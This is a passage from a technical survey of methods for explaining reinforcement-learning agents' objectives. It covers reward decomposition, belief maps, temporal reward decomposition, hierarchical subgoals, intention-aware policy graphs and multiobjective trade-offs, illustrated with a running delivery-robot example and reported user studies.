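The most important limitation is that Towers and colleagues define an agent's goal as the reward function it was trained on and mark participants' answers against it. This is a reasonable starting point, because they chose reward functions that should lead to visibly different behaviour. But they observed that the agents sometimes made poor moves for their supposed goals, and suggest longer training or better algorithms as a remedy. If an agent rewarded for surviving had learned to chase energy pills, a participant who recognised this from the video would have been marked wrong. A wrong answer can therefore mean that the explanation failed to convey the agent's goal, or that it conveyed a goal different from the training reward.

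## Explaining a preset objective by splitting the reward

The delivery robot's Q-values at the junction, 3 for the short route and 4 for the long one, each combine time and safety into one number. Reward decomposition instead gives the agent a separate Q-value for each part of the reward. In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018), programmers label the types of reward in their code so that explanations can refer to them. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) shows how an agent can learn the separate values correctly and how to turn them into short explanations.

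The designer first divides the reward into named types, such as arrival, time and safety, which add up to the original reward. The Q-values then add up in the same way:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a), \qquad Q_\pi(s,a) = \sum_c Q_{\pi,c}(s,a)$$

Here $Q_{\pi,c}(s,a)$ is the total reward of type $c$ that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$. The agent still chooses the action with the highest total across all types, so the split doesn't change its objective. In a deep agent, each type has its own network or its own outputs from a shared network.

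### One policy for every part

The Q-values add up only if every part describes the same policy. Juozapaitis and colleagues ensure this with a small change to Q-learning. After each step, the agent finds the next action with the highest *total* value and uses that action to update every part:

$$a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q_c(s,a) + \eta\left[r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^+)\right]$$

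They proved that, for values kept in a table, each part converges to its correct value under the usual conditions for Q-learning.

Each part can instead use its own best next action, but the parts are then based on different futures. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) did this in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* to speed up learning, since each part depends on fewer features of the environment. Their agent played Ms. Pac-Man better than humans.

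Suppose the delivery robot passes a lift one step before the junction. The lift would take it to its destination in five steps with no risk of slipping, so it is worth $10 - 5 = 5$. Driving on to the junction is worth $-1 + 4 = 3$. If each part maximises for itself, however, the time part assumes that the robot will take the short route and the safety part assumes that it will take the long one. The estimate for driving on becomes

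$$10 + (-1 - 3) + 0 = 6$$

The robot drives past the lift and gets 3 points instead of 5. Its explanation would also be wrong, because it would describe a four-step route with no risk of slipping, which doesn't exist.

Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that their summed values generally don't lead to the best policy. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that an agent trained this way in their grid world of cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure stopped directly below the treasure and kept moving into a wall. Moving up would have earned the treasure and ended the game. The treasure value for moving into the wall was calculated as if the agent would take the treasure afterwards, and the gold value as if it would fetch the gold, so the summed value counted both rewards.

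An earlier paper, *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003), keeps the parts consistent by using SARSA, an algorithm that updates each value with the action the agent actually takes next. The parts then all describe the policy used in training, which includes random exploration. Agents usually stop exploring after training, so the values may include losses from random mistakes that the agent no longer makes. Reducing exploration wouldn't solve this problem, because an explanation also requires accurate values for the actions the agent rejects, and the agent has to try those actions to learn their values.

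### Comparing two actions

To explain why an agent prefers action $a_1$ to action $a_2$, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract the parts of one from the parts of the other. They call the result a *reward difference explanation*:

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

A bar chart can show one bar for each type. The table gives the differences between the long and short routes for four versions of the delivery robot, all of which turn left. Arrival is worth 10 on either route, so it makes no difference.

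| Robot | Time | Safety | Mail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −3 | +4 | 0 | +1 |
| Slip penalty of 20 | −3 | +10 | 0 | +7 |
| Mail robot | −3 | 0 | +4 | +1 |
| Slips do no damage but cost eight extra steps | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The first and last robots get identical SARFA maps, but the reward differences show that one avoids damage and the other avoids delay.

A list of differences can become long. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention an agent for the video game Dota 2 whose reward has more than ten types. They therefore define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which keeps only the types needed to justify the choice. Let $d$ be the total disadvantage of the chosen action:

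$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0} |\Delta_c|$$

The positive half of the explanation, $\text{MSX}^+$, is the smallest set of types whose combined advantage is greater than $d$:

$$\text{MSX}^+ = \arg\min_M |M| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > d$$

A program can find this set by adding advantages, starting with the largest, until their sum exceeds $d$. For the original robot, $d = 3$. Safety has an advantage of 4, so it is a sufficient reason on its own.

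The negative half, $\text{MSX}^-$, shows why the choice needs every advantage in $\text{MSX}^+$. It is the smallest set of disadvantages that would outweigh those advantages if the least of them were missing:

$$v = \sum_{c \in \text{MSX}^+} \Delta_c - \min_{c \in \text{MSX}^+} \Delta_c$$

$$\text{MSX}^- = \arg\min_M |M| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{c \in M} -\Delta_c > v$$

For the original robot, $v = 4 - 4 = 0$, so $\text{MSX}^-$ contains time. The whole explanation is that 4 points of safety outweigh 3 points of time.

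The method shortens the explanation more when there are more types of reward. Suppose the long route is better by 4 for safety, 3 for mail and 1 for quietness, and worse by 5 for time and 1 for battery use. The disadvantages total 6, so justifying the long route takes both safety and mail, which total 7. Without mail, safety's 4 points would be outweighed by time's 5 alone. The explanation therefore mentions safety, mail and time, and leaves out quietness and battery use.

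The explanation should keep the sizes of the differences. If it lists only the reward types, it will be "safety against time" whether the slip penalty is 8 or 20.

### What the parts can reveal to developers

Juozapaitis and colleagues also split the reward in Lunar Lander, a game in which an agent fires a rocket's engines to land on a pad. The game has rewards for landing, crashing and using fuel, as well as shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning. The shaping rewards depend on the rocket's angle, its speed, its distance from the pad and whether its legs touch the ground.

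When the agent fired its main engine near the pad, speed and distance dominated the minimal explanation for that decision. The researchers had expected avoiding a crash to matter most, but the rewards for landing and crashing hardly affected the decision. These rewards generally had little effect elsewhere too.

This result weakens the argument that a preset objective leaves little to explain. The researchers knew the whole reward function, but they were still surprised by which parts decided the agent's actions. The result shows that "it is trying to land safely" would be a poor account of how the agent compared its actions, though it doesn't show that the agent had some other goal, since the shaping rewards were there to help it land.

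Separate values can also expose errors in training. In the agent whose parts each maximised their own reward, some reward types that could only bring penalties had large positive Q-values. Correct estimates could not be positive, but a single total would probably have hidden the error. The researchers traced it to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the network's weights, which had produced small positive values early in training that later updates amplified.

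In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) extended the approach to actor-critic agents, which learn a policy alongside their value estimates. Their version performed about as well as the original algorithm, and they used the separate values to find and fix problems in both agents and environments.

### Testing reward bars on non-experts

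In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested whether reward bars help people without AI training. They recruited 124 participants at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which its tank had to attack an object in one of four quadrants. The agent gained points for damage to enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends.

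The researchers randomly assigned sessions to four conditions, in which participants saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. The bars showed six types of reward for each of the four possible targets. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the target and then saw the agent's choice with their group's explanation. At the end, they described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

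| Comparison of description scores | Result |
|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | Higher with both (p = 0.005) |
| Everyone with reward bars against everyone without | Higher with bars (p = 0.012) |
| Everyone with saliency maps against everyone without | Somewhat higher with maps (p = 0.086) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the result for saliency maps is not significant. Only the group with both explanations did significantly better than the group with neither.

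People learned different things from the two explanations. Of the 46 participants who said that the agent was maximising its score, 36 had seen reward bars. The agent had a flaw that the researchers called "paranoia", in which it predicted large losses from damaging its friends even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned by SARSA, and its random actions in training had sometimes hit friends. Only eight participants noticed this flaw, and all eight had seen the bars. Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Ten of the 15 who mentioned this had seen the maps.

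The scoring may have favoured the bars. A quarter of the basic marks were for saying that the agent maximised its score, and the tutorial had introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. Some participants may have earned those marks by repeating the tutorial.

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer article on the same experiment, also reports that people with reward bars, alone or with saliency maps, found the task significantly more mentally demanding than people with saliency maps alone. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together. At three decisions, this group made the worst predictions and the group with no explanation made the best. The group with both explanations could also view more saliency maps than the saliency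 group, so its better descriptions and heavier mental load may not come from combining the two explanations.

It is unclear whether the bars helped people predict actions overall. They seemed to help at the three decisions where an enemy tank was present, but at two of these, no group did better than chance. The agent ignored enemy tanks if it had another enemy to attack, and none of the six reward types was for tanks.

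The experiment doesn't show whether reward bars help people tell different objectives apart, because everyone watched the same agent. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports two more relevant user studies, in which reward decomposition was generally more useful than video summaries for identifying agents' priorities, though the videos also helped when the priorities differed only slightly. Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023) point out that reward bars don't show what the agent would do after each action. They added a visual comparison of the chosen behaviour with an alternative, and people did significantly better with this combination than with either explanation alone.

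Towers and colleagues got weak results when they asked people to identify an agent's goals from its expected rewards, but they split the rewards by time rather than by type. Bars labelled "dots" or "ghosts" would have made the task much easier, because those labels nearly name the goal.

### Who chooses the parts

The designer usually chooses the labels and can split the same reward in many ways. Suppose the delivery robot's designer divides safety into damage to the robot and damage to the parcels, each worth 2 points at the junction. Neither alone outweighs the 3 points lost on time, so the minimal explanation must now include both, even though the robot's behaviour and total Q-values have not changed.

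Some rewards, such as a single point for winning at chess, also have no obvious parts. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019) note in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* that earlier methods for splitting a reward either needed prior knowledge of the environment or did without it and performed worse. Even if a program finds parts that help an agent learn, people may not be able to give them meaningful names.

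Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, use a language model to split the reward. The language model identifies the parts of the reward in the training code and rewrites the code to return each one separately. The system then simulates what the agent will do and records the rewards of each type. They tested the system on an agent that controls two pumps to keep the water in two of four connected tanks at set levels. According to one explanation, the agent first concentrated on correcting the second tank's level and later corrected both.

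This approach works on an already trained agent. It also keeps the parts consistent, because the simulated agent follows a single policy. However, it requires the reward code and a simulator. Kim and colleagues also judged the explanations only through examples from this one task. Simulated rewards may differ from the agent's own estimates. If the agent chose badly because it overestimated an action, the simulation would show the bad result but not the estimate that led to the choice.

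Reward decomposition is still a fairly small part of the field. Saulières counts 10 works that explain expected outcomes through rewards, many of them by decomposition, and 16 that describe future states. Researchers in other fields have begun to take it up. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) includes both reward difference and minimal sufficient explanations in its survey of methods for wireless networks.

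### Expected reward and motive

A reward bar combines how bad an outcome is with how likely the agent thinks it is. The 4 points that the robot expects to lose by slipping could come from a 50% risk of losing 8 points or a 20% risk of losing 20. The bystander who knew the reward function could divide 4 by 8 to get the robot's estimate of the risk, 50%, and see that it was higher than hers. Someone who didn't know the reward function could not work out the penalty or the risk from the bar alone.

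A split reward can also describe behaviour that had a different motive. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) values football players' actions by splitting expected reward into weighted tactical features. The values estimate the reward that follows an action if play continues as it does in the recorded data. They can show which features made a pass valuable under the model's reward function, but the player may have passed for another reason.

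An artificial agent has a closer connection to its reward, because training shaped its behaviour to increase it. But the bars may be out of date. After the engineer makes the mail worthless, the mail robot's bar at the junction still shows +4 for mail until the robot has made more trips. The bar correctly explains why the robot turns left, but it overstates the reward the robot will get.

The robot that learned to head for green doors is harder to explain. Its network may predict 10 points for arrival whenever it sees a green door, even if the door belongs to a cupboard. The bar would be labelled "arrival" because the designer gave that name to this part of the reward, and an observer would conclude that the robot was trying to reach its destination. Comparing the predicted reward with the reward received would reveal the mistake, but only if someone tested the robot with a green door in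 the wrong place.

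## Explaining the outcomes and subgoals an agent is heading for

From a safety bar of −4, the bystander can tell that the delivery robot expects trouble on the short route, but not where the trouble would come or what the robot would do afterwards. Some methods try to supply these details by describing the future the agent expects. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argued that nobody can extract such a description from an ordinary trained agent, because its Q-values don't contain the information.

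### Why a value does not reveal a route

Their example is an environment with three states and two actions:

| State | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Go to the upper state, 0 points | Go to the lower state, 0 points |
| Upper | Finish with 2 points | Finish with 1 point |
| Lower | Finish with 1 point | Finish with 2 points |

A trained agent gets 2 points whichever way it goes, so both actions at the start have a Q-value of 2. Someone who knows only that the start is worth 2 can't tell which state the agent expects to pass through. The delivery robot would pose the same problem if the penalty for a slip were 6. Both routes would then be worth 4, and driving towards the junction from one step away would be worth 3 whichever route the robot took next.

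Yau and colleagues state as a theorem that if an environment has more than one optimal policy, no method can produce this kind of explanation after training. Their proof supports the narrower claim that no method can recover the expected future from a value in *every* environment, since one environment where the inference fails is enough to show that. It doesn't show that the inference fails wherever two policies tie. For example, a robot with two buttons that both turn it left has two optimal policies but only one possible future. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, also read the proof as a single counterexample, but added that it still casts doubt on post-hoc explanations of this kind (review on NeurIPS's page for *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, 2020).

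The theorem therefore rules out any general method for predicting an agent's future from a Q-value, including one that relies on how earlier agents with similar Q-values behaved.

The whole Q-function isn't enough to tell where the agent is heading either. Swapping the destinations of the two actions at the start would leave every Q-value the same, but each action would lead to the other state. An observer also needs to know where the actions lead. They can then follow the highest-valued action from state to state, and in this example the only unknown is how the agent breaks the tie at the start.

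A simulator supplies that knowledge. The same reviewer called simulating the agent "a pretty easy thing to do" and asked what the researchers' method offered beyond it. A simulation shows what the agent will do now, while its Q-values reflect what happened in training. Suppose the delivery robot gets new tyres that slip on only 10% of crossings, and an engineer simulates it before it has learned from them. The simulated robot still turns left. If the engineer forces it down the short route, it nearly always stays upright, so the left turn looks like a mistake. To understand the turn, the engineer would need to know that half the crossings in training ended in a slip, which a simulator of the original conditions would show, if one still existed.

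### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues propose recording the missing information while the agent learns. For each state $s$ and action $a$, their *belief map* $H(s,a)$ lists how many times the agent can expect to visit every pair of state and action from then on, with later visits discounted. The update rule copies Q-learning, except that a mark for the pair just visited replaces the reward:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

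$$H(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,H(s,a) + \eta\left[\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\,H(s',a^*)\right]$$

The mark $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a map with a 1 for the present pair and 0 everywhere else. A belief map is *consistent* with the Q-values if multiplying each expected visit by its reward, and adding up the results, gives the Q-value:

$$\sum_{x,b} H(s,a)[x,b]\;R(x,b) = Q(s,a)$$

This requires a fixed reward for every entry. Crossing the spill sometimes costs 1 point and sometimes 9, so the delivery robot needs a separate entry for having slipped. Yau and colleagues made the same kind of change for blackjack, where they added states for winning, drawing, losing and going over the limit. The robot's map for the short route is then:

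| Entry | Expected visits | Reward | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Crossing the spill | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Having slipped | 0.5 | −8 | −4 |
| Last step | 1 | +9 | +9 |
| Total | | | 3 |

A reward bar would show only the −4. The map shows the 50% risk and the 8-point penalty separately, so the bystander could see that the robot predicts more slips than she does.

The proof that the map always matches the Q-values is by induction. Before training, both contain only zeros, so they agree. Now assume that they agree before some update, and multiply the updated map by the rewards. The old map contributes the old Q-value, the mark contributes the reward for the present pair, and the next pair's map contributes the next pair's Q-value:

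$$(1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\left[R(s,a) + \gamma\,Q(s',a^*)\right]$$

This is exactly the new value that Q-learning computes, so the two still agree after the update.

A belief map is close to the successor representation, but the agent doesn't use it to choose actions. That makes it useful for finding outdated values. After the mail loses its value, combining the mail robot's map at the junction with the old rewards still gives 8, the value the robot acts on, but combining it with the new rewards gives 4. The difference shows that the left turn depends on a reward that no longer exists.

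#### Two blackjack players

In blackjack, a player draws cards to get as close as possible to 21, loses by going over ("going bust"), and may stop at any time. Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained agent with one trained on a small, fixed set of recorded experience. Both held cards worth 7 while the dealer showed a 5. The poorly trained agent tended to stop too early because, as its belief map showed, it expected to go bust more often if it drew a card. A simulation would have shown the early stopping but not the mistaken expectation behind it.

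The reviewer who had asked about simulation accepted that researchers could engineer such a mismatch, but wanted evidence that it matters in realistic settings. Another reviewer asked how anyone could confirm that the maps show an agent's intent, and suggested testing them on an agent whose intent is known in advance. Yau and colleagues did confirm that multiplying the maps by the rewards reproduces the Q-values, but this check of the arithmetic doesn't establish that the maps show intent.

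The word "intent" overstates what a map contains. If the long corridor runs past a canteen, the delivery robot's map will include a visit to the canteen, although the robot gains nothing there. Only the rewards show which outcomes the robot was trained to achieve and which just happen on the way.

#### Belief maps for deep agents

The guarantee doesn't carry over to deep networks. Yau and colleagues point out that a network starts with random weights, so the map and the Q-values disagree from the start. The inductive step fails too, because each update to a network's shared weights also changes other estimates. When the map and the Q-values have separate networks, these side effects may differ. They accept that a deep agent's map could show the wrong intention.

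Deep agents still yielded usable maps on small tasks. In one task, a taxi fetches a passenger and drives to a destination. Comparing the maps for a table-based agent's best and second-best actions revealed two different routes that were equally good, an example of the ambiguity in the theorem. The deep agent's maps were fuzzier but similar.

Size is a greater obstacle. The taxi task has 500 states and 6 actions, so it has only 3,000 Q-values, but a full belief map has 9 million entries. For larger problems, Yau and colleagues suggest mapping concepts that people recognise, such as a pinned knight in chess, but they didn't test this.

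### Expected rewards, step by step

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, record much less. Their *temporal reward decomposition* is the technique behind the expected-reward summaries in the Ms. Pacman experiment. The network has one output for the expected reward at each of the next $N$ steps and another for everything after that:

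$$q(s,a) = \left(\mathbb{E}[r_t],\ \ \mathbb{E}[\gamma r_{t+1}],\ \dots,\ \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{N-1} r_{t+N-1}],\ \ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \ge N} \gamma^i r_{t+i}\Big]\right)$$

The outputs add up to the ordinary Q-value, because the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations. The individual outputs can't be recovered from the Q-value alone.

In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 and 3.52, which look much alike. The lists are very different:

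| Direction | Now | 1 step later | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Without discounting, both routes would be worth 4, so the drone flies down only because it gets the coins sooner.

The agent learns the list by shifting the next state's list along one place. After each step, the reward just received becomes the target for the first output. Each later target is the discounted value one place earlier in the next state's list, except the last, which combines that list's final two values. With $N = 3$, the delivery robot's list one step into the long corridor is −1, −1, −1 and 8. Shifting it and putting the first step's −1 in front gives −1, −1, −1 and 7 for the turn at the junction, which adds up to 4, as before. The researchers found that training only on the total didn't produce the right list,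 which makes sense because many lists have the same total.

Existing agents have to be retrained to produce the extra outputs. Towers and colleagues took published Atari agents as teachers and trained new networks, first on the teachers' recorded play and then on their own, with a penalty for departing from the teacher's policy. Predicting 25 steps ahead, the new agents scored 399 in Breakout, 1,444 in Space Invaders and 2,756 in Ms. Pacman, compared with 387, 1,324 and 2,433 for their teachers. Training ran only about 10% more slowly. However, the explanation describes the new agent rather than its teacher. The new agent's Q-values came close to the teacher's, but the higher scores suggest the two don't behave identically.

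In Space Invaders, one agent predicted a reward every 8 or 9 steps, which fits how often it can shoot an alien. Its predictions were confident for the first two rewards, 6 and 15 steps ahead, but spread over several steps for the third and fourth. Researchers can also make a separate saliency map for each predicted reward, where an ordinary saliency map would merge them. In Breakout, the map for the next step's reward concentrated on the ball, and the map for the reward 40 steps ahead gave more weight to the bricks.

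The list shows when the agent expects a reward but not what the reward is for. The delivery robot's expected rewards on the short route are −1, −5 and +9. They would be the same if the robot never slipped but always lost an extra 4 points on the second step. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) addresses this by also splitting each step's expected reward into named parts, and its method can predict events instead of rewards. The simulations by Kim and colleagues also split rewards by both step and type. They work with an already trained agent without contradicting the theorem, because the simulator supplies the information that the Q-values lack.

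### Agents that set subgoals

Another approach is to build a hierarchical agent whose high-level policy sets subgoals that people can read. Bonaert and colleagues (2020) call the resulting explanations goal-based. The current subgoal explains the agent's present action, and planned subgoals show where it is heading without requiring a simulation.

*Hierarchical goals contextualize local reward decomposition explanations* (Rietz, Magg and colleagues, 2022) shows why reward bars may need a subgoal beside them. A simulated robot has to visit two places, one on its left and one on its right, in either order, while avoiding an obstacle that mainly matters for trips to the left. The researchers first trained an agent without subgoals and split its reward into navigation and obstacle avoidance. From the middle of the arena, both orders are equally good. The bars there slightly favoured moving right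 and gave little weight to the obstacle. An observer might conclude that the robot would continue to the place on the right, but it could also take one step right and then turn back past the obstacle. When the researchers edited the state so that the robot had already visited the right-hand place, the obstacle bars grew, which shows that the bars depended on a plan they didn't display.

In the second version, a high-level network chooses one of 121 points on a grid, and a low-level network gets up to 10 steps to reach it. Rietz and colleagues compared two situations that differed only in the chosen point:

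| | Obstacle between robot and subgoal | Obstacle out of the way |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred step | South | East |
| Main reason according to the bars | Avoids greater obstacle penalties | Better for navigation |

The obstacle value for a step east was ten times as large in the first situation as in the second, even though the step ends in the same place. The values differ because they also cover the steps that follow, which lead past the obstacle only in the first situation. Without knowledge of the subgoal, this difference can look like an error.

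A subgoal explains an action much as a destination explains a turn. If the bystander is told that the hospital robot turned left because its subgoal is the charger, she knows what the turn is for and can predict the next few turns. But she still doesn't know why the robot is going to the charger now instead of finishing its delivery.

The choice of subgoal is easier to explain when a handwritten rule makes it than when a network does. If a rule sends the robot to the charger when its battery falls below 20%, the rule and the battery reading fully explain the choice. If a network chooses by comparing Q-values, the original problem recurs at the higher level, and an explanation must show why charging had a higher value than delivering. Rietz and colleagues' design allows for reward bars at the high level too, but in their experiment they did not split the high-level network's reward. The subgoals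 therefore show which side their robot will visit first, but not why.

The method also requires a lot of manual design. The researchers chose the grid of possible subgoals, the parts of the reward and a separate reward function for each level. They didn't test the explanations on users. They report that the low-level network's value estimates kept changing long after the agent was succeeding almost every time, so the same action could get different bars depending on when training stopped.

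### Intentions assigned from outside

All these methods need access to the agent or to a simulator. An *intention-aware policy graph* needs only a record of its behaviour. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, build one in three stages:

1. A person chooses simple facts with which to describe each state, such as what the agent is holding. The program counts how often the agent takes each action in each described state, and which state follows.
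2. The person proposes a *desire*, such as delivering soup, and defines it as a particular action in a particular set of states.
3. The program calculates the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil the desire from each state. This probability is the agent's *intention* $I_d(s)$.

In a state where the agent can't fulfil the desire immediately, its intention is the average of its intentions in the states that may follow:

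$$I_d(s) = \sum_{a,\,s'} P(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a)\,I_d(s')$$

The program attributes an intention only if this probability reaches a *commitment threshold*. Raising the threshold makes the explanations more reliable but lets the program explain less of the behaviour. To explain an action, the program checks whether the action raises the probability of fulfilling an attributed intention.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on Overcooked, a game in which two agents put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it. They watched 1,500 episodes and proposed desires to start cooking, to add further onions and to serve. With a threshold of 50%, they could attribute an intention to one agent 77% of the time, and it fulfilled these intentions with 91% probability. In another kitchen, they could attribute an intention to agents that specialised in serving only about 15% of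 the time. Only serving earned points in training, so for the agents that learned to cook, the researchers had used the graph to confirm a subgoal that wasn't in the reward function.

Stretches without an intention can also be informative. One agent had none for about 80 steps, and it turned out that its partner wasn't passing it a plate. In another case, an agent held a dish in front of finished soup, but its intention to serve was just 50.5%. The graph showed that it often gave up when its partner was near the plates, apparently leaving the job to the partner.

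But an intention in this sense is a prediction, and it needn't identify a motive. The researchers included an agent that acted at random. In the few states where luck was likely to lead it to fulfil a desire, the program attributed an intention to it. These intentions appeared highly reliable, but they came up less than 0.1% of the time, which reveals that the agent was acting at random. A regular side effect of a competent agent's behaviour would be harder to distinguish from a motive. If someone proposed that the delivery robot desires to pass the canteen, its intention to do so would be 100% whenever it turned left. The graph also doesn't show why an agent has a desire. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues leave that question for future work, arguing that a desire should already make sense to the person who proposed it.

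### What each method has to record

The methods differ most in how early someone has to decide to use them.

| Method | Required during training | Required afterwards | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief map | Expected visits to every state and action | The rewards, to see which visits matter | Whether the map is accurate, if the agent is a deep network |
| Temporal reward decomposition | Expected reward at each step | Nothing more | What each reward is for |
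| Simulation, as by Kim and colleagues | Nothing | A simulator and the reward code | What the agent expected, if training conditions were different |
| Subgoals with reward bars | A hierarchy and split rewards, designed in advance | The current subgoal | Why the agent chose that subgoal |
| Intention-aware policy graph | Nothing | Many observed episodes and a person's guesses about desires | Whether an outcome is an aim or a side effect |

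A developer who still has the training environment can work around most of these limits by retraining the agent or simulating it. An accident investigator may have only the trained network and a log of what it did. Yau and colleagues suggest that belief maps could help in such cases, but only if the developer recorded them before the accident. They also warn that a wrong map could lead people to blame the wrong party, and they can't rule out wrong maps for deep agents.

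## Agents with several objectives: deep multiobjective reinforcement learning

Dazeley and colleagues' main example of agents whose objectives need explaining is agents trained with deep multiobjective reinforcement learning. At each step, such an agent receives a list of rewards, one for each objective. The delivery robot could receive −1 for time and 0 for safety after an ordinary step, but −1 and −8 after a slip. The list doesn't show how much delay the robot should accept to avoid a slip, so a person or a program has to decide that separately.

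### The Pareto front and the weights

The expected return of a policy $\pi$ is now a list too:

$$\mathbf{V}^\pi = (V^\pi_1, \dots, V^\pi_n)$$

Both routes earn 10 points for arrival, so we can leave those points out. The short route then has an expected return of $(-3, -4)$ for time and safety, and the long route has $(-6, 0)$. Neither is better on both objectives. A third route with 7 steps and a 25% chance of a slip would have $(-7, -2)$. There would be no reason to take it, because the long route is faster and safer. The long route *dominates* this third route, meaning it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the *Pareto set*, and their returns form the *Pareto front*. In *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023) note that a problem with five objectives can have hundreds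 of such solutions.

Choosing among them requires a *utility function*, which turns the list into one number. The usual choice is a weighted sum:

$$u(\mathbf{V}) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V} = w_1 V_1 + \dots + w_n V_n$$

The weights are at least 0 and add up to 1. If safety has weight $w$ and time has weight $1-w$, the two routes are worth

$$\text{long: } -6(1-w), \qquad \text{short: } -3(1-w) - 4w$$

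The long route is better by $7w - 3$, so the robot turns left when $w$ is above 3/7, or about 43%. With equal weights, it makes the same choices as the original robot. At $w = 5/7$, it acts like the robot with a slip penalty of 20, because a slip counts as much as $8w/(1-w) = 20$ steps.

Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) point out in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* that fixed weights reduce the problem to one with a single reward, which reward decomposition can already explain. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) argues for keeping the objectives separate, because adding them up in advance leaves the developer to make a trade-off that the people affected should make, and makes it harder to adapt when their preferences change.

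When the weights can change, an explanation has to include them. The long route is worse than the short one by 3 for time and better by 4 for safety, whatever the weights are, so this comparison alone can't distinguish a robot with $w = 1/2$ from one with $w = 5/7$.

The explanation should also mention where the weights came from. Suppose one robot always has a safety weight of 5/7, while another normally has 1/3 but switches to 5/7 when it carries glass. Both turn left today, but the second will drive straight ahead on its next trip without glass.

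Weights can also mislead people who don't know the scale of the rewards. If the designer had recorded a slip as −4 instead of −8, a robot with equal weights would cross the spill. Telling the bystander that the robot treats a slip as equal to a delay of eight steps is clearer than saying that safety counts for 50%.

### Choices that no weights describe

Suppose a side corridor offers a route with 5 steps and a 25% chance of a slip, so its expected return is $(-5, -2)$. Neither of the other routes dominates it, but no weights would make the robot choose it, because it beats the long route only if $w$ is below 1/3 and the short route only if $w$ is above 1/2. Yang and colleagues use the term *convex coverage set* for the returns that are best under some set of weights. The side corridor's return is on the Pareto front but outside this set.

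A hospital could still have good reason to want this route. If it wants the fastest route with at most a 25% risk of slipping, the robot should take the side corridor. Any explanation that cites a safety weight would then be false.

With only the original two routes open, a robot with this limit and a robot with equal weights both turn left. If building work lengthened the long route to 30 steps, the robot with equal weights would cross the spill, because it treats a slip as equal to an eight-step delay. The robot with the limit would still take the long route, however long it became.

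Algorithms that rely on linear weights can't find policies like the one that uses the side corridor. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* introduces Pareto Q-learning, which doesn't use these weights and can learn the whole Pareto front if the agent explores enough.

Limits are also difficult for Q-learning because it makes one decision at a time. Suppose a trip passes two wet patches, each with a 20% chance of a slip and so an expected loss of 1.6 points. Avoiding the first takes ten extra steps, and avoiding the second takes two. If the limit is an expected loss of 2 points for the whole trip, the robot should cross the first patch and avoid the second. But an agent that checks only the rest of the trip against the limit will cross the second patch when it gets there, because 1.6 is below 2. Crossing both would bring the expected loss to 3.2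 points, so the agent has to avoid the first patch and take the longer detour.

*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) tested forms of multiobjective Q-learning on a task called Space Traders. A basic version ended up with the desired policy in only 1 of 20 runs, while a version that chooses among whole policies did so in 14. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) tested another variant on the same task, with a threshold on one objective, and found that the policy the agent rated best changed frequently. An explanation that cites only the threshold can therefore describe the designer's intention rather than the agent's learned behavior.

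### Training one network for every set of weights

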